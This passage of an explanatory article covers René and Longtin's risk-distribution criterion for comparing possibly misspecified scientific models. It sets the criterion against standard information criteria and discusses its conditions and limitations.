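| Minimum description length (MDL) | Best fit, minus a penalty for the ability to fit any data at all | All possible data sets |
| Expected log predictive density (elpd) | Expected log score on new data | Test data from the same process |
| René and Longtin's criterion | Risk distributions | Test data from the same and from altered processes |

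The Bayes factor, BIC, AIC and MDL compare families of models, because they average over the parameters or refit them. They can't choose among the four nerve cell models, which share the same equations and differ only in their parameter values. The elpd is the risk multiplied by the number of observations, so it comes closest to René and Longtin's criterion, but people mostly apply it to Bayesian models.

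In the tests, the evidence for one model over another grew without limit under all five standard criteria as the data set grew, because differences in log-likelihood add up. In the river example, the data are 2.6 times as probable under θ = 0.5 as under θ = 0.45 after four storms, and about 15 billion times as probable after a hundred similar storms. The average difference per storm stays at 0.23. René and Longtin use this average and a spread that does not shrink to zero, so their probabilities level off. The exception is a model that matches the true process exactly, whose risk distribution does shrink to a point.

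This growth is correct if all future data come from the same unchanging process, but it is misleading if someone reads it as confidence that the better model will still be better in another laboratory.

Other researchers had anticipated parts of the approach. René and Longtin credit Richard Golden with tests that compare the risks of possibly wrong models and can also end with neither model preferred. Those tests do not allow for variation between replications, so with enough data any difference in risk becomes significant. René and Longtin also discuss the posterior predictive null check of Moran, Cunningham and Blei, which can show whether two models' predictions are distinguishable, but not which model is better.

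### Conditions and weak points

RWTH Aachen's *New publication in Nature Communications* (2025), an announcement from René's university, describes the theory as applicable to any type of generative model, from graphs to neuroscience. Under the paper's conditions, the model must give a probability distribution for each observation, the modeller must be able to simulate any amount of data from it, and every actual observation must have a probability above zero. GLUE runs without a noise term fail the last condition, as their infinite log score showed, so a hydrologist would first have to add an error model, which GLUE was designed to avoid.

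The method also needs held-out data, because it has no complexity penalty to guard against overfitting. A hydrologist with a short record, or a physician with few patients, may not be able to spare the data. René and Longtin suggest that their method might be combined with the leave-one-out techniques that estimate the elpd, but they have not done so.

Making the variation proportional to the gap is the simplest choice, and René and Longtin describe their criterion as an imperfect solution. According to the PyPI page for their software, *emdcmp*, they chose the hierarchical beta process partly because it made it easy to prove that the area under the curves is finite, and other processes might be faster or statistically more robust.

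A large set of candidates also makes wrong rejections more likely, because a model is rejected as soon as one competitor beats it convincingly. Prinz and colleagues' search produced thousands of parameter sets, and even a thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs. René and Longtin do not say how the threshold should rise with the number of models. They propose comparing the models in stages, with a large c to remove the clearly worse ones and a smaller c for those that remain. This makes the comparisons sharper but does not correct for how many there are.

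All the experiments in the paper, including those on the neuron and the hot body, use simulated data. They show that the method can work when the modeller knows what varies between replications. Only repeated measurements can show whether misfit in one real experiment predicts the variation in the next. With records from several rain gauges, for example, a hydrologist could compute the risk distribution from one gauge and check how often the risks measured at the others fall inside it.
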